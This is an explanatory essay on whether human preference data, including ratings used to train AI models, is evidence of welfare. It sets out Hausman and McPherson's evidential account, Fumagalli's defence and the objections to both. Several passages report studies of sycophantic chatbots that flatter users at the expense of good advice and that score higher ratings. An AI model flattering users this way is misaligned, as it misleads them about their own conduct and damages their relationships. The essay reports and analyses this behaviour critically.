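# Whether human preference data can serve as evidence of human welfare

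## What preferences, welfare and preference data are

A preference, as economists and philosophers mostly use the word, is a person's ranking of one option above another, all things considered. Welfare (or well-being, or a person's interests) is how well a person's life goes for that person. People tend to want things that are good for them, but philosophers have long disagreed about how preferences and welfare are connected. Some think that a person's welfare just consists in getting what they prefer, while others think that preferences are a sign of welfare that can mislead. Economists have faced this problem for decades, because they judge policies by what people choose and what they will pay for. Developers of AI assistants now face it too, because they train these systems partly on preference data, which are recorded choices, comparisons, ratings, usage or stated wishes used to infer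 what people prefer.

A user who has fallen out with a friend might ask an assistant who was in the wrong. In one answer, the assistant assures the user that their reaction made sense and that they owe nobody an apology. In another, it explains how the evening may have looked to the friend and suggests a message that might help them reconcile. The user gives the flattering answer five stars and the useful one three. What can those ratings show about the user's welfare?

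People do behave roughly like this. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 participants to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version of the chatbot was sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with and flattered the user at the expense of good advice. Participants who got that version rated its answers about 9% higher in quality than the other participants rated theirs. They were also surer that they had been right in the conflict (by about one point on a seven-point scale) and less willing to repair the relationship (by about half a point). Each participant talked to only one version, so nobody in this experiment chose flattery over candour after seeing both. The version published in *Science* under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments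 with 2,405 participants in all.

The flattered users may have ended up worse off, but the findings don't establish this. The researchers measured intentions to make amends, and some friendships are not worth mending. Inferring a user's welfare from star ratings takes further steps.

### Three claims behind one rating

Someone who treats the five stars as good news about the user may be claiming any of these:

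- The rating shows a preference. The user really does rank the flattering answer above the useful one.
- The preference is evidence of welfare. Since the user prefers the flattering answer, it is more likely to be the better one for them.
- Satisfying the preference is welfare. The user is better off with the flattering answer because they prefer it, and there is nothing more to being better off than that.

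The stars may not even show a preference. A preference is a ranking of options all things considered, but people often rate an answer in only one respect. The user might give an answer five stars for kindness while knowing that, overall, they would rather have had the other one. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticize AI developers for routinely treating judgments against a particular norm as if they were overall preferences.

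If the preference is real, the evidential account treats it as evidence of welfare, while the constitutive view holds that satisfying it is welfare. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, draws this distinction and says that preference satisfaction theories take the constitutive view. On the simplest version of that view, the user can hardly be mistaken about which answer is better for them, because preferring it is what makes it better. The evidential account allows for such mistakes, so it makes sense to ask how often people in the user's position make them. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, defend the evidential account for people who are concerned with their own interests and judge them reasonably well.

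"Satisfaction" can mean a feeling or the fulfilment of a preference. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people each discussed policy topics with one of four versions of a language model, three with different instructions and one with none. Participants rated their satisfaction at 3.76 out of 5 for the version instructed to put accuracy first and 4.41 for the version without special instructions. These ratings report how people felt about a conversation. A preference is satisfied if the preferred state of affairs comes about, and Fumagalli stresses that this need not involve any feeling. A user who wants their friendship to survive has that preference satisfied if it survives, even if the conversation that saved it was annoying.

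### Theories of welfare

Whether the flattering answer makes the user better off depends on what welfare is. Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families, following a scheme that Derek Parfit set out in 1984. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* describes the scheme as standard and then argues against it, but the scheme is adequate for this case.

Hedonism holds that welfare is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, its best-known modern defender, held that a pleasure matters according to how long it lasts and how intense it is. A hedonist can give the stars some weight, because the flattering answer is pleasant to read and the useful one hurts. But hedonism counts pleasure and pain over a whole life, and the rating reflects only a few minutes of it. If the friendship would have brought years of enjoyment, that would have outweighed a few unpleasant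 minutes. The usual objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person whatever experiences they most enjoy for the rest of their life, without their knowing they were in it. Nozick thought it would be a big mistake to plug in. Flattery has a little of the same flaw, since it makes people feel they behaved well whether or not they did.

Preference satisfaction theories (philosophers often say "desire theories") are the constitutive view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* traces their dominance to welfare economics, where economists turned to preferences because pleasure is inside people's heads and hard to measure. They thought they could infer preferences from choices. If welfare is the satisfaction of whatever a person currently prefers, the flattering answer is better for the user as far as that preference goes. Few philosophers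 stop at this version, because the user presumably also wants to keep the friend, and may want that more. A comprehensive version therefore counts desires across the whole life.

Even that is not enough for someone who doesn't know what they are choosing between. The Encyclopedia's example is an orphan brought up in a monastery, who can stay a monk or become a cook or a gardener outside. He stays because he has no conception of life outside, though his life might have gone better there. Informed versions of the theory therefore count only preferences based on accurate information and considered judgment. Ideal versions count what the person would prefer with complete information and unlimited cognitive powers.

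The user who gave five stars probably doesn't know whether the assistant would have taken the friend's side just as warmly. Naveed and Fain also ran their four versions on 1,591 pairs of stories, each pair telling one conflict from opposing sides. The version with the strongest instructions to flatter cleared both parties of blame in 63% of the pairs, compared with 25% for the version without special instructions and 19% for the accuracy-first version. A user who learned that the assistant would have supported the friend too might value its support less. If so, their informed preference differs from the one in the rating.

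It is less clear that the useful answer would benefit this user on a desire theory. According to the Encyclopedia, a person must actually have a desire to gain from its fulfilment. If the user would want candour only after learning more, candour now fulfils no desire of theirs. A theory that still counts it as a benefit is really an objective list theory that uses desires as a guide to what is on the list.

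Objective list theories hold that certain things, often including friendship and knowledge, are good for people in ways that don't reduce to pleasure or to getting what they want. By this standard, the flattering answer does badly if it leads the user to lose a friend and leaves them with a false belief about their own conduct, even though they gave it five stars. Critics find such theories elitist because they seem to count things as good for people who neither want nor enjoy them. One reply is a hybrid theory, on which the listed items benefit a person only when that person also enjoys or wants them.

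So the star rating comes close to settling whether the user is better off only if welfare is the satisfaction of current preferences and the rating records such a preference. A hedonist needs to know how the user felt over the following months. Someone who believes in informed preferences needs to know what the user would prefer with better information, and the actual rating is only evidence of that. Many defenders of the constitutive view therefore also need an account of preference data as evidence.

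### Kinds of preference data

The user in the quarrel left a rating, but could have left other traces, and they don't all record the same thing.

Economists have relied most on choices, and they call the preferences they infer from them revealed preferences. In the last experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), for example, 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI system, then picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The sycophantic system got 54.6% of the picks, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it had understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their pick gave the most useful advice. The choices are therefore decent evidence of which system people wanted to talk to, but a poor guide to whose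 advice would serve them.

Stated preferences are what people say they want when asked. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people named truthfulness most often as a value they wanted from AI, but their own participants rated the accuracy-first version of the system lower. These results don't quite contradict each other, because the instructions changed the system's manner as well as its readiness to disagree, and participants may have disliked the manner.

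A rating scores a single answer, for example from one to five or with a thumbs up or down. These scores may have little to do with results. In a second experiment by Naveed and Fain, 198 other people wrote emails and revised them with feedback from one of the four versions. The researchers found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails, though the grader was a language model and the tasks may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

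In a pairwise comparison, a person sees two answers to the same request and indicates which is better. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on that training method, Lambert (2025) reports that developers often collect these judgments on a five- or eight-point scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and then keep only which side won. An eight-point scale has no midpoint, so it rules out ties. Lambert also points out that both answers may be wrong, in which case the winner is just the less bad of the two.

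Usage data are a by-product of ordinary use, collected without asking people anything. They include how long people stay on a page, when they close the tab, and whether they repeat a question. If a user returns to an AI assistant the next evening to discuss the same quarrel, the assistant may have been a comfort the first time, or it may have been no help.

### How comparisons train an assistant

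Lambert describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in three basic steps. Developers first train a language model to respond to requests. They then collect preference data and use them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model.

The reward model takes in a request and an answer and puts out one number, r. To connect these numbers with people's comparisons, developers mostly use a formula that goes back to Bradley and Terry in 1952, and which *RENEW* (2026) gives in an equivalent form:

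P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Here exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Suppose the reward model gives the flattering answer (A) a score of 2 and the useful answer (B) a score of 1. Then r(B) − r(A) is −1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the predicted probability that a person prefers the flattering answer is 1/1.37, or about 73%. Equal scores would give 50%, and scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%, because the probability depends only on the difference between the scores.

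Training works in the opposite direction, using the comparisons to find the scores. For each comparison, developers penalise the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer the person chose. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose the flattering answer and 1.31 if they chose the useful one. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the penalty over the whole dataset. If 73 people in 100 prefer the flattering answer, the average penalty for this pair is lowest when that answer scores almost exactly 1 point higher than the useful one.

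To train the assistant, developers have it answer many requests, score each answer with the reward model, and make the high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. They usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. This training can make the assistant give the answer most people prefer almost every time. Suppose only our two answers exist, the assistant starts out equally likely to give either, and the drift penalty has weight w. The best policy then gives the flattering answer exp(1/w) times as often as the useful one. If w is 0.2, that is about 148 times as often, so the assistant flatters more than 99% of the time, even though 27 people in 100 preferred the useful answer.

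The score r is the number that best predicts which answer people pick under the instructions they were given. If they pick longer answers, r goes up with length. None of the terms represents welfare, and Lambert accordingly calls preference data a "proxy signal".

Researchers sometimes interpret r in the formula as utility. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a common model of human choice, Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × U), where U is the option's expected utility to the chooser and β measures how reliably people choose the option with the most utility. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they get closer to always choosing the best option. With two options and β set to 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula with U in place of r. But calling the number "utility" assumes that people's departures from the best option are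 random. A consistent leaning towards flattery isn't random, so it becomes part of the fitted U, and no positive value of β will rank the useful answer first again.

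## Hausman and McPherson's argument that preferences are evidence of welfare

Economists infer welfare from preferences most openly in cost-benefit analysis. To advise a city on whether to build a bridge, they estimate how much the people who want it would pay for it and subtract what the people who don't want it would need as compensation. *The Evidential Solution?*, a student thesis on this debate (Pach, 2020), uses the example of a new crossing over the Maas in Rotterdam. Suppose only three residents care about it. Anna would pay €400 for the crossing, Bram would pay €300, and Carla, who lives next to the planned road, would need €500 in compensation. The net benefit is €200, so the analysis favours building, leaving construction costs aside.

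To conclude that the crossing would be good for these people overall, economists must assume that what people would pay shows what they prefer, and that satisfying people's preferences makes them better off. In 2009 the philosopher Daniel Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson argued that the second assumption is false as economists usually understand it, and that economists can often manage without it.

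In Rotterdam, for example, Anna may never cross the river herself but would pay €400 for the crossing because it would get her brother to work faster. Her bid is then evidence of his welfare and very little evidence of hers. If her brother also bids for his own saved time, the analysis counts his benefit twice. Bram may want the crossing because he mistakenly believes it will halve his commute. If it actually sends more traffic down his street, satisfying his preference would make him worse off.

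Hausman and McPherson conclude that welfare is not preference satisfaction, because people sometimes prefer things for other people's sake or because of false beliefs. This seems to leave welfare economics resting on a mistaken theory. They offer what they call a partial defence, which drops the claim that welfare consists in satisfying preferences but keeps preferences as a source of information about welfare. The defence is also partial because, as Pach notes, they treat preferences as rankings that we can't compare across people, so we can't use their argument to determine whether €400 matters as much to Anna as to Carla.

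### The case against the constitutive view

Anna's €400 counts against the constitutive view only if it expresses a preference in the relevant sense, which a defender of the view might deny. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, a chapter of his later book on preferences, Hausman (2011) therefore examines what "preference" could mean.

One could define a preference as a ranking of options by how much the person expects to benefit from them. People would then prefer whatever they believed was best for them, and those with correct beliefs would prefer what was best for them, but only because of how preference was defined. Anna's willingness to pay for her brother's sake would also no longer show a preference, so economists couldn't infer preferences from what people would pay without first asking why they would pay it.

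In everyday speech, people often contrast what they would prefer with what they think they ought to do. A woman who visits a sick colleague out of duty might say that she would have preferred to stay at home. If welfare were the satisfaction of preferences in this sense, people would always be worse off when they acted on a moral commitment against their preferences. Hausman finds that implausible. Doing the right thing may sometimes be bad for a person, but a theory of welfare shouldn't imply that it is bad whenever the person would have preferred to do something else.

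He therefore thinks that anyone who defines welfare by preferences has to use "preference" as economists do, to mean a ranking based on everything the person cares about, including duty and generosity. On this definition, Anna does prefer the crossing. But people care about many things besides themselves, so getting what they prefer won't necessarily benefit them.

Bram's case is less damaging, because a defender of the constitutive view can say that only informed preferences count. Bram wouldn't want the crossing if he knew about the traffic, so the view no longer implies that building it is good for him. In a passage that Fumagalli quotes, Hausman and McPherson accept that this restriction resolves "most of the difficulties" with counting people's actual preferences. But it doesn't help with Anna's case, because she already understands the effects of the crossing.

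Hausman and McPherson also object that the fact that someone prefers one thing to another doesn't make it better for them, "no matter what conditions one imposes" on the preference. For example, if someone wishes to be a chimera, a creature made from parts of different animals, fulfilling this wish seems by itself to do them no good.

The constitutive view implies that someone who wants to be a chimera gains something by becoming one, even if it brings no fame, pleasure or other benefit. If that seems wrong, then perhaps fulfilling ordinary wishes doesn't benefit people by itself either. This is harder to judge from ordinary wishes, because people usually want things like health, company and interesting work, which are plausibly good for them whether or not they want them.

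A committed defender of the constitutive view can reject the intuition. If someone has thought about an outcome for years, knows what it would be like and still wants it more than anything, it is not absurd to say that their life goes better when it happens. The example is probably most persuasive to people who were already unsure. Anna is a harder case for the view because her preference is ordinary, and parents, donors and voters often form ones like it.

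### The evidential argument

Hausman and McPherson's alternative has two conditions, and the 2009 version of the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person prefers A to B.
2. In forming this preference, the person is concerned with their own interests.
3. The person is a reasonably good judge of what will serve those interests.
4. So A is probably better for the person than B.

Hausman and McPherson argue that if someone is concerned with their own interests, we can infer from their preference for A that they believe A is better for them. If they are also a good judge of what is better for them, that belief is likely to be true. The argument does not require that A be better because the person prefers it. Similarly, a good forecaster's prediction of rain is evidence that it will rain, but does not cause the rain.

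The conclusion includes "probably" because even reasonably good judges make mistakes. A diner who picks the fish might have enjoyed the lamb more. Hausman and McPherson claim only that preferences are reliable indicators of welfare when the conditions hold, so occasional mistakes like this don't refute them.

Hausman defended the same view in the book, in the chapter that follows his attack on the constitutive view. Hausman (2011), in *Preferences in Welfare Economics*, calls his thesis "apparently paradoxical", since he holds that welfare economics presupposes no theory of welfare at all. Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, sets out the version in the book with three assumptions and with choices as the starting point:

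1. The person has true beliefs about which options are available and what they involve.
2. The person is competent to evaluate what is good for them.
3. The person's choice aims at their own well-being.
4. The person chooses A over B.
5. So the choice is evidence that A is better for the person than B.

The main change is that being a good judge is now two conditions, one about facts and one about evaluation. This is useful in practice because the two failures have different remedies. A traffic forecast could correct Bram's mistake. But suppose a man accepts a job knowing that he will work eighty hours a week, and wrongly thinks that the salary will matter more to him than his evenings. He already has the facts, so more of them may not help.

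The argument also now starts from a choice, which an economist can observe, whereas the 2009 version started from a preference. Hersch uses the two interchangeably, as economists often do, but what someone chooses can differ from what they prefer, as one of his own examples shows.

### Arsenic, cigarettes and a sandwich

Hersch tests the three assumptions on the example of a woman who is offered a drink containing arsenic. If she correctly believes that drinking it will kill her, can judge that dying would be bad for her, and aims at her own well-being, she will refuse it. Her refusal is then good evidence about what is good for her, although we already knew that the drink would be bad for her.

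She might drink it because she doesn't know what arsenic is and thinks the drink is harmless, in which case the condition about true beliefs fails. Or she may know that it will kill her but be in such a fragile state that she wrongly judges death to be good for her, which is a failure of competence. (Hersch takes no stand on suicide, and adds that she could also wrongly judge death to be bad for her.) In his third variation, she knows that the drink will kill her and that dying would be bad for her, but drinks it because only her death will convince the authorities that there is arsenic in the water supply of millions of people. Her beliefs are true and her judgment is sound, but she isn't aiming at her own good.

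An observer who recorded only that she drank it couldn't tell these cases apart. To infer anything about her welfare from the choice, the observer would also need to know what she believed and what she was trying to do. This limits the method, since economists like to study choices partly so that they don't have to ask what people think and want.

A more ordinary case is the smoker who knows she could quit and correctly judges that smoking is bad for her, but carries on out of weakness of will. Hersch presents this as a choice that doesn't aim at the chooser's well-being, so the third assumption fails. But if a preference is a ranking of options all things considered, a smoker who wants to quit may well prefer quitting to smoking. Her preference is then good evidence of her welfare, and the mistake is to infer from her buying cigarettes that she prefers to smoke.

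Her purchases are a bad guide to what is good for her on either description, but the descriptions differ over whether anything else about her is a good guide. If weakness of will makes her choose against her preference, an economist could still learn about her welfare from her saying she wants to quit, or from her paying for nicotine patches. So whether "her preferences" are evidence of her welfare may depend on which record of them someone consults.

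In Hersch's last example, a mildly hungry person gives their sandwich to a famished stranger, knowing that they will stay hungry and be slightly worse off. The only condition not met here is that the person aims at their own good. The gift therefore doesn't show that the giver is better off without the sandwich. If the giver is a good judge of other people's needs, it may be decent evidence that the stranger is better off with it, and Anna's €400 may likewise be evidence about her brother. An economist who wants to use such preferences has to know whose good the person was trying to promote.

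The giver may end up better off if being generous turns out to be more rewarding than having lunch. But this would be a lucky side effect, and the choice gave us no particular reason to expect it.

### Why the argument needs no theory of welfare

The evidential argument seems to lead back to the dispute it was meant to avoid. Hausman admits that an economist has to know something about what is good for people to tell whether someone is a competent judge of their own good. If knowing this requires a philosophical theory of welfare, economists can't use preferences as evidence of welfare until philosophers agree on one.

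Inferring welfare from preferences doesn't depend on which theory of welfare is true. If hedonism is true, a good judge of her own interests can predict well what she will enjoy. If an objective list theory is true, she recognises the value of things like friendship and knowledge. Either way, when such a person seeks her own good and prefers A to B, A is probably better for her.

This shows that the conclusion follows on any of the theories, but not that anyone meets the conditions. To check whether people meet them, Hausman turns to platitudes, claims about welfare that nearly everyone accepts. His examples are that enjoyment contributes to well-being and that illness diminishes it. He thinks economists, like everyone else, can know such things without a theory of what is ultimately good for people and why. Hausman and McPherson made a similar point in 2009, arguing that if people in general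 can judge what is good for themselves and others, then presumably economists can too.

People marked thermometers at the temperatures of melting ice and boiling water long before they had a good theory of temperature. They agreed on a few fixed points and trusted the instrument in between. On Hausman's view, platitudes can supply similar fixed points for welfare.

Hersch suggests that a platitude is a commonly accepted claim about what is good for people, other things being equal. For example, it could be a platitude that a weekend of recreation is better for a person than a weekend of work, even though Hersch's imaginary character Casey would be better off skipping rock climbing for one weekend if the work paid him an extra million dollars. In principle, researchers could find out whether a claim is a platitude by asking enough people whether they agree with it. Hersch leaves open how many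 people have to agree and whose agreement matters.

Hersch argues on Hausman's behalf that economists have reason to study people's choices even if they already know from platitudes what is good for people, because platitudes are too few and too obvious to answer the questions policymakers face. No platitude settles whether school uniforms should be cotton or polyester, or whether the law should require people to have health insurance. Economists can instead use platitudes to find the kinds of situation in which people choose well, and then trust people's choices in similar situations that no platitude covers.

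Suppose an economist wants to know whether the workers at a factory would be better off with four long shifts a week or five short ones. No platitude about welfare answers this question, but it is a platitude that injuries are bad for people. The economist can therefore check whether the workers know which machines are dangerous and avoid them when they have nothing to gain by using them. If they do, they seem to understand their working conditions and to look after themselves, so their choice between the shift patterns is some evidence of which would be better for them. If many of them choose long shifts to have a free day for looking after their parents, their choice of shifts is no longer similar to their avoidance of dangerous machines, because they are not considering only their own good.

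Whether the extrapolation holds depends on how similar the cases are. People could be good at avoiding a dangerous machine, where the danger is easy to see, but poor at choosing between shift patterns, which requires predicting how they will feel after months of ten-hour days. Hersch grants the extrapolation for the sake of argument but objects that platitudes would support other measures of well-being just as well. The philosopher Alexander Sarch, whose reply Pach summarises, finds the conditions themselves ambiguous.

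### When a condition fails

On the constitutive view, satisfying a preference that counts towards welfare in itself makes the person better off, so others have some reason to satisfy it. On the evidential account, they may not have this reason. Hausman (2012) argues in *Why Satisfy Preferences?* that the best reason for policy to respond to people's preferences is that they are, in some circumstances, good evidence of what will benefit them. When they are not, he thinks there is little reason to satisfy them.

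It is safer to conclude only that when a condition fails, we have little reason to act on the preference as a guide to the person's welfare. There may still be other reasons to act on it. Hausman notes that most economists would also give weight to freedom, rights and justice, and Hersch mentions the view that a democratic government should carry out the will of the people whether or not it is good for them. A city might have to respect Bram's vote on the crossing even after learning that he has misread the plans.

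The preferred option may still be good for the person when a condition fails. Someone who has never heard of arsenic might pick the clean glass by luck. But the choice is weak evidence of what would be good for them, so other evidence is needed to establish that.

The account's usefulness therefore depends on how often the conditions hold. Fumagalli quotes Hausman's 2016 acknowledgement that, taken together, they "are often not met". They can also hold to different degrees, as the phrase "reasonably good judges" allows. A person probably meets them well enough when choosing a breakfast cereal for the hundredth time, but may not when choosing a pension for the first time.

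The user who gave five stars to an AI assistant's flattering answer may fail all three conditions. They don't know how the assistant would have treated the friend, may have rated only the assistant's kindness, and may be too angry to judge what the friendship is worth to them. On Hausman's account, a developer who can't rule out these problems shouldn't take the five stars as a reliable sign that the answer benefited the user, even if the user sincerely preferred it.

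### Fumagalli's defence of informed preferences

Hausman and McPherson's alternative is needed only if the constitutive view fails. Roberto Fumagalli, a philosopher at King's College London, thinks the informed version of that view survives their objections. He claims that economists and philosophers are justified in relying on it, though not that it is the only plausible theory of welfare.

In the version he defends, satisfying a preference counts as welfare only if the preference rests on accurate information about the options and is consistent with the person's other preferences. The main consistency condition is transitivity, which requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to also prefer A to C.

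Fumagalli cites work showing that people who violate transitivity are vulnerable to a sure loss. Suppose Dora prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea, and would pay €1 each time to trade up. She starts with tea. She pays €1 to swap it for juice, €1 to swap the juice for coffee, and €1 to swap the coffee for tea, so she ends up with tea again and €3 less. Fumagalli also points to experiments in which people were willing to revise intransitive choices once they noticed them, which suggests that they regard transitivity as a standard they ought to meet.

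Fumagalli requires preferences to be reasonably informed, but not completely informed or perfectly consistent. Critics of theories with the stricter requirements object that a person with unlimited knowledge and mental powers would be so different from the actual person that their preferences might be irrelevant to the actual person's good. Another objection is that if complete information includes knowing the true theory of welfare, then a theory that requires it explains nothing. Fumagalli's weaker requirement avoids both problems, but he then has to say how much information is enough. He thinks this may justifiably vary with the people and choices involved.

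Some economists doubt that researchers can find out what people's informed preferences are. They say that people who choose inconsistently may have no rational inner self with a settled ranking of the options. Fumagalli replies that the theory doesn't require one, and cites a method developed by Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. Under this method, option A is unambiguously better for a person than option B if the person never chooses B when A is available. Bernheim and Rangel exclude choices that rest on a demonstrable mistake about the options.

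For example, Erik eats at an office canteen that changes its layout from day to day. He takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front, but never takes soup when he could have either. The method ranks cake and fruit above soup, and leaves open which of the two is better for him. If he once took the cake only because he misread a label and thought it was free of nuts, the method discards that choice. Similarly, if Erik's willingness to pay for lunch varies between €3 and €5 depending on how the menu presents it, the researcher reports the range.

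Researchers can add other evidence, such as eye-tracking data on whether people looked at all the options, or factual questions that test whether they understood the choice. This answers the claim that informed preferences are impossible to find, but it yields little where people's choices are inconsistent throughout, as Bernheim concedes. It also requires someone to decide first what is relevant to welfare, for example that the nuts matter to Erik's well-being and the position of the cake doesn't.

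None of this addresses Hausman and McPherson's most basic objection, that preferring something doesn't make it good for a person, however well informed the preference is. Fumagalli's main reply is that the constitutive view is less demanding than it looks. He distinguishes the fundamental constituents of welfare from intermediate ones, whose place in a person's welfare depends on the fundamental ones. A defender of informed preferences can agree that friendship, health and enjoyment are parts of a good life and valuable in themselves. They only have to add that each is part of a particular person's good life because that person has an informed preference for it.

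This does weaken the chimera example somewhat. The example works only if we set aside enjoyment and everything else that might come with being a chimera, and consider whether fulfilling the wish benefits the person in itself. Fumagalli can say that fulfilling a preference normally benefits people *through* things like enjoyment, so we should expect little benefit to seem left once we remove them. Still, a wish could survive full reflection and bring no enjoyment, friendship or anything else of that kind. The theory then implies that fulfilling it benefits the person anyway, unless its defender adds another condition. People who already found that implausible probably won't change their minds.

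He also argues that we shouldn't reject the theory over a few disputed cases. Most informed preferences concern people's own lives, and people usually know whether those preferences have been satisfied. Every other theory of welfare has disputed cases too. This seems fair for wishes to be a chimera, but it is less convincing for preferences like Anna's, which are common and matter a lot when a government adds up what people would pay for a clean river or a foreign aid budget. Fumagalli says that defenders of informed preferences can take different positions on such cases. That is true, but the objection remains until one of them offers a position that works.

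A theory that defines welfare as preference satisfaction would most naturally count only self-interested preferences. But if "self-interested" means "aimed at one's own good", the definition is circular, because it uses the idea of a person's good to explain what a person's good is. Hausman and McPherson can use the same restriction without circularity because they treat preferences as evidence of welfare and don't try to define it.

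Fumagalli's positive argument is that satisfying informed and consistent preferences tends to bring people greater benefits than satisfying confused ones. The claim is plausible, and Dora's lost €3 illustrates it. But it supports the evidential account at least as well as his own. We can only say that satisfying informed preferences *tends* to bring greater benefits if we can recognise a benefit without checking that an informed preference was satisfied. For example, losing €3 is a loss for Dora because money is useful to her.

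The objection from false beliefs therefore doesn't apply to informed preferences, as Hausman and McPherson nearly concede. The chimera objection applies only in part, since many strange wishes would disappear with better information. Informed preferences are still open to the objection that some preferences are for other people's sake, and to the objection that wanting something doesn't by itself make it good for anyone.

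An economist advising Rotterdam would often make the same recommendation on either view. Both give reason to discount Bram's €300 once it is clear that he misunderstood the traffic plans. The views may disagree about Anna's €400. She knows what the crossing will do and has thought about it, so on the informed view as it stands, building it makes her better off. On Hausman and McPherson's account, her bid is not evidence that she would be better off, and the economist would have to ask her brother about the crossing's benefits.

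## Objections to the evidential account and the replies

Preferences could be evidence of welfare without being good enough evidence for a cost-benefit analysis. Sarch (2015) takes roughly this position in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*. He thinks Hausman and McPherson's defence of welfare economics is unfinished because they still have to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough, or at least the best evidence we have.

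### What counts as a self-interested preference

Hausman and McPherson's argument applies only to people who are concerned with their own interests, so an economist has to know which preferences are self-interested. "Self-interested" has at least three possible meanings here.

Hausman and McPherson's argument relies on the inference that if a person's preference is self-interested, they believe they will be better off if it is satisfied. We can't infer this if "self-interested" only describes what a preference is about. Suppose Farid wants a motorbike. His preference is self-interested in this sense because it is only about his own life. But he may expect to crash the bike, think it will be bad for him, and want it anyway.

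"Self-interested" could instead describe a person's reason for a preference. Farid's preference would then be self-interested if he wanted the bike because he thought it would be good for him. The inference from preference to welfare now works, but the economist has to find out why people want things, and people often have several reasons. Farid's sister may want a flat near the school partly for her children's sake and partly because she hates driving.

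A more lenient reading requires only that people prefer A to B exactly when they think A is better for them, whatever their reasons for the preference. Farid's sister meets this requirement if she thinks the flat near the school is also better for her, even though she would be moving mostly for the children.

Whether "self-interested" describes a person's reasons or this kind of agreement, her preferences are evidence of her welfare mainly because they reflect her judgment of her own good. A critic could object that such judgments then replace preferences as the evidence. If Farid's sister is a good judge and thinks the flat is better for her, the economist already has grounds to believe it, and her preference for the flat seems to add no further evidence.

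How much the preference adds to the judgment depends on a point of logic. The lenient reading defines a self-interested preference by a statement of the form "P iff (Q and (Q iff R))", where "iff" means "if and only if". Suppose Greta could retire at 60 or at 65. Let P be that she has a self-interested preference for retiring at 60, Q that she prefers retiring at 60, and R that she thinks retiring at 60 would be better for her. On the lenient reading, her preference is self-interested exactly when she has it and it matches her judgment.

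Let P be "she has a self-interested preference for the option", Q be "she prefers the option" and R be "she thinks the option would be better for her". When Q is true, "Q iff R" is true only if R is also true, so "P iff (Q and (Q iff R))" simplifies to "P iff (Q and R)". We can't drop Q or R from this by logic alone. We would also have to assume that Q and R always go together. Suppose Greta thinks that retiring at 60 would be better for her but prefers to work until 65 so that she can pay off her son's debts. R is then true and Q is false, so she has no self-interested preference for retiring at 60. A principle that kept only R would wrongly count her as having one.

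The assumption is harmless for the people Hausman and McPherson have in mind, whose preferences always match their judgments. But for those people, economists can use either the preference or the judgment, whichever is easier to find out. The objection therefore leaves preferences useful as indirect evidence, because they show what people think is good for them. Economists could also ask people directly, though people may answer a survey less carefully than they decide when to stop earning.

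### How reliable preferences need to be

Hausman and McPherson require people to be reasonably good judges of their own good, but give no threshold. Sarch asks them to show that preferences are reliable enough, and to do that they would have to say how reliable preferences need to be.

A single threshold of reliability seems unlikely to suit all purposes. A council choosing between two park bench designs can follow residents' preferences even if residents are only slightly better than chance at picking the bench that suits them, because a mistake would do little harm. A ministry deciding whether to let people spend their pensions at 40 should require much greater reliability. Hausman could therefore reply that "reliable enough" depends on the decision. This is reasonable, but economists would then have to defend their use of preferences case by case, and most cost-benefit analyses contain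 no such defence.

One could also argue that preferences are worth using because no better evidence is available. Sarch asks for an argument for this claim too. The "best" available evidence might be the most accurate or the most practicable. Suppose a health service wants to know whether a knee operation makes patients better off. It could ask patients beforehand what they would pay for the operation, or measure their pain and walking distance six months afterwards. The later measurements are probably more accurate about this operation. But the health service can ask about willingness to pay before it has operated on anyone, and it can ask the same question about hearing aids and ambulances and get all the answers in euros.

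These practical advantages do bear on welfare in one way, since a moderately accurate measure that covers every option may lead to better decisions than a very accurate one that covers only one. An economist could have good reason to use willingness to pay even while admitting that it is the poorer evidence in the case of the knee operation.

The reliability of preferences may also depend on which theory of welfare is true. Consider Hana, a lawyer who can become a partner at her firm or take a quieter job near her home. If hedonism is true, she chooses well only if she can predict how much she will enjoy each job over many years. If achievement is good for people whether or not they enjoy it, she also has to recognise how much the partnership would be worth as an achievement. She might do one of these well and the other badly.

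Although the evidential argument works on any theory of welfare, an economist may need a theory to tell how often its conditions hold. Hausman would presumably reply that economists can test people's judgment against platitudes about welfare. But Hana's success in avoiding injuries and spoiled food shows little about her judgment of careers. This is probably the hardest part of showing that preferences are reliable enough, because the choices on which theories of welfare disagree are often the ones where an economist most wants guidance.

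### Hersch's objection that other measures pass the same test

Hersch is willing to suppose that people often meet Hausman's conditions, but he objects that this gives economists no reason to favour preferences over other measures of well-being. Economists could instead ask people how satisfied they are with their lives as a whole, as the World Values Survey does. They could also use the Day Reconstruction Method, in which people list the previous day's events and report how strongly they felt various emotions during each, or look at life expectancy, literacy and crime rates.

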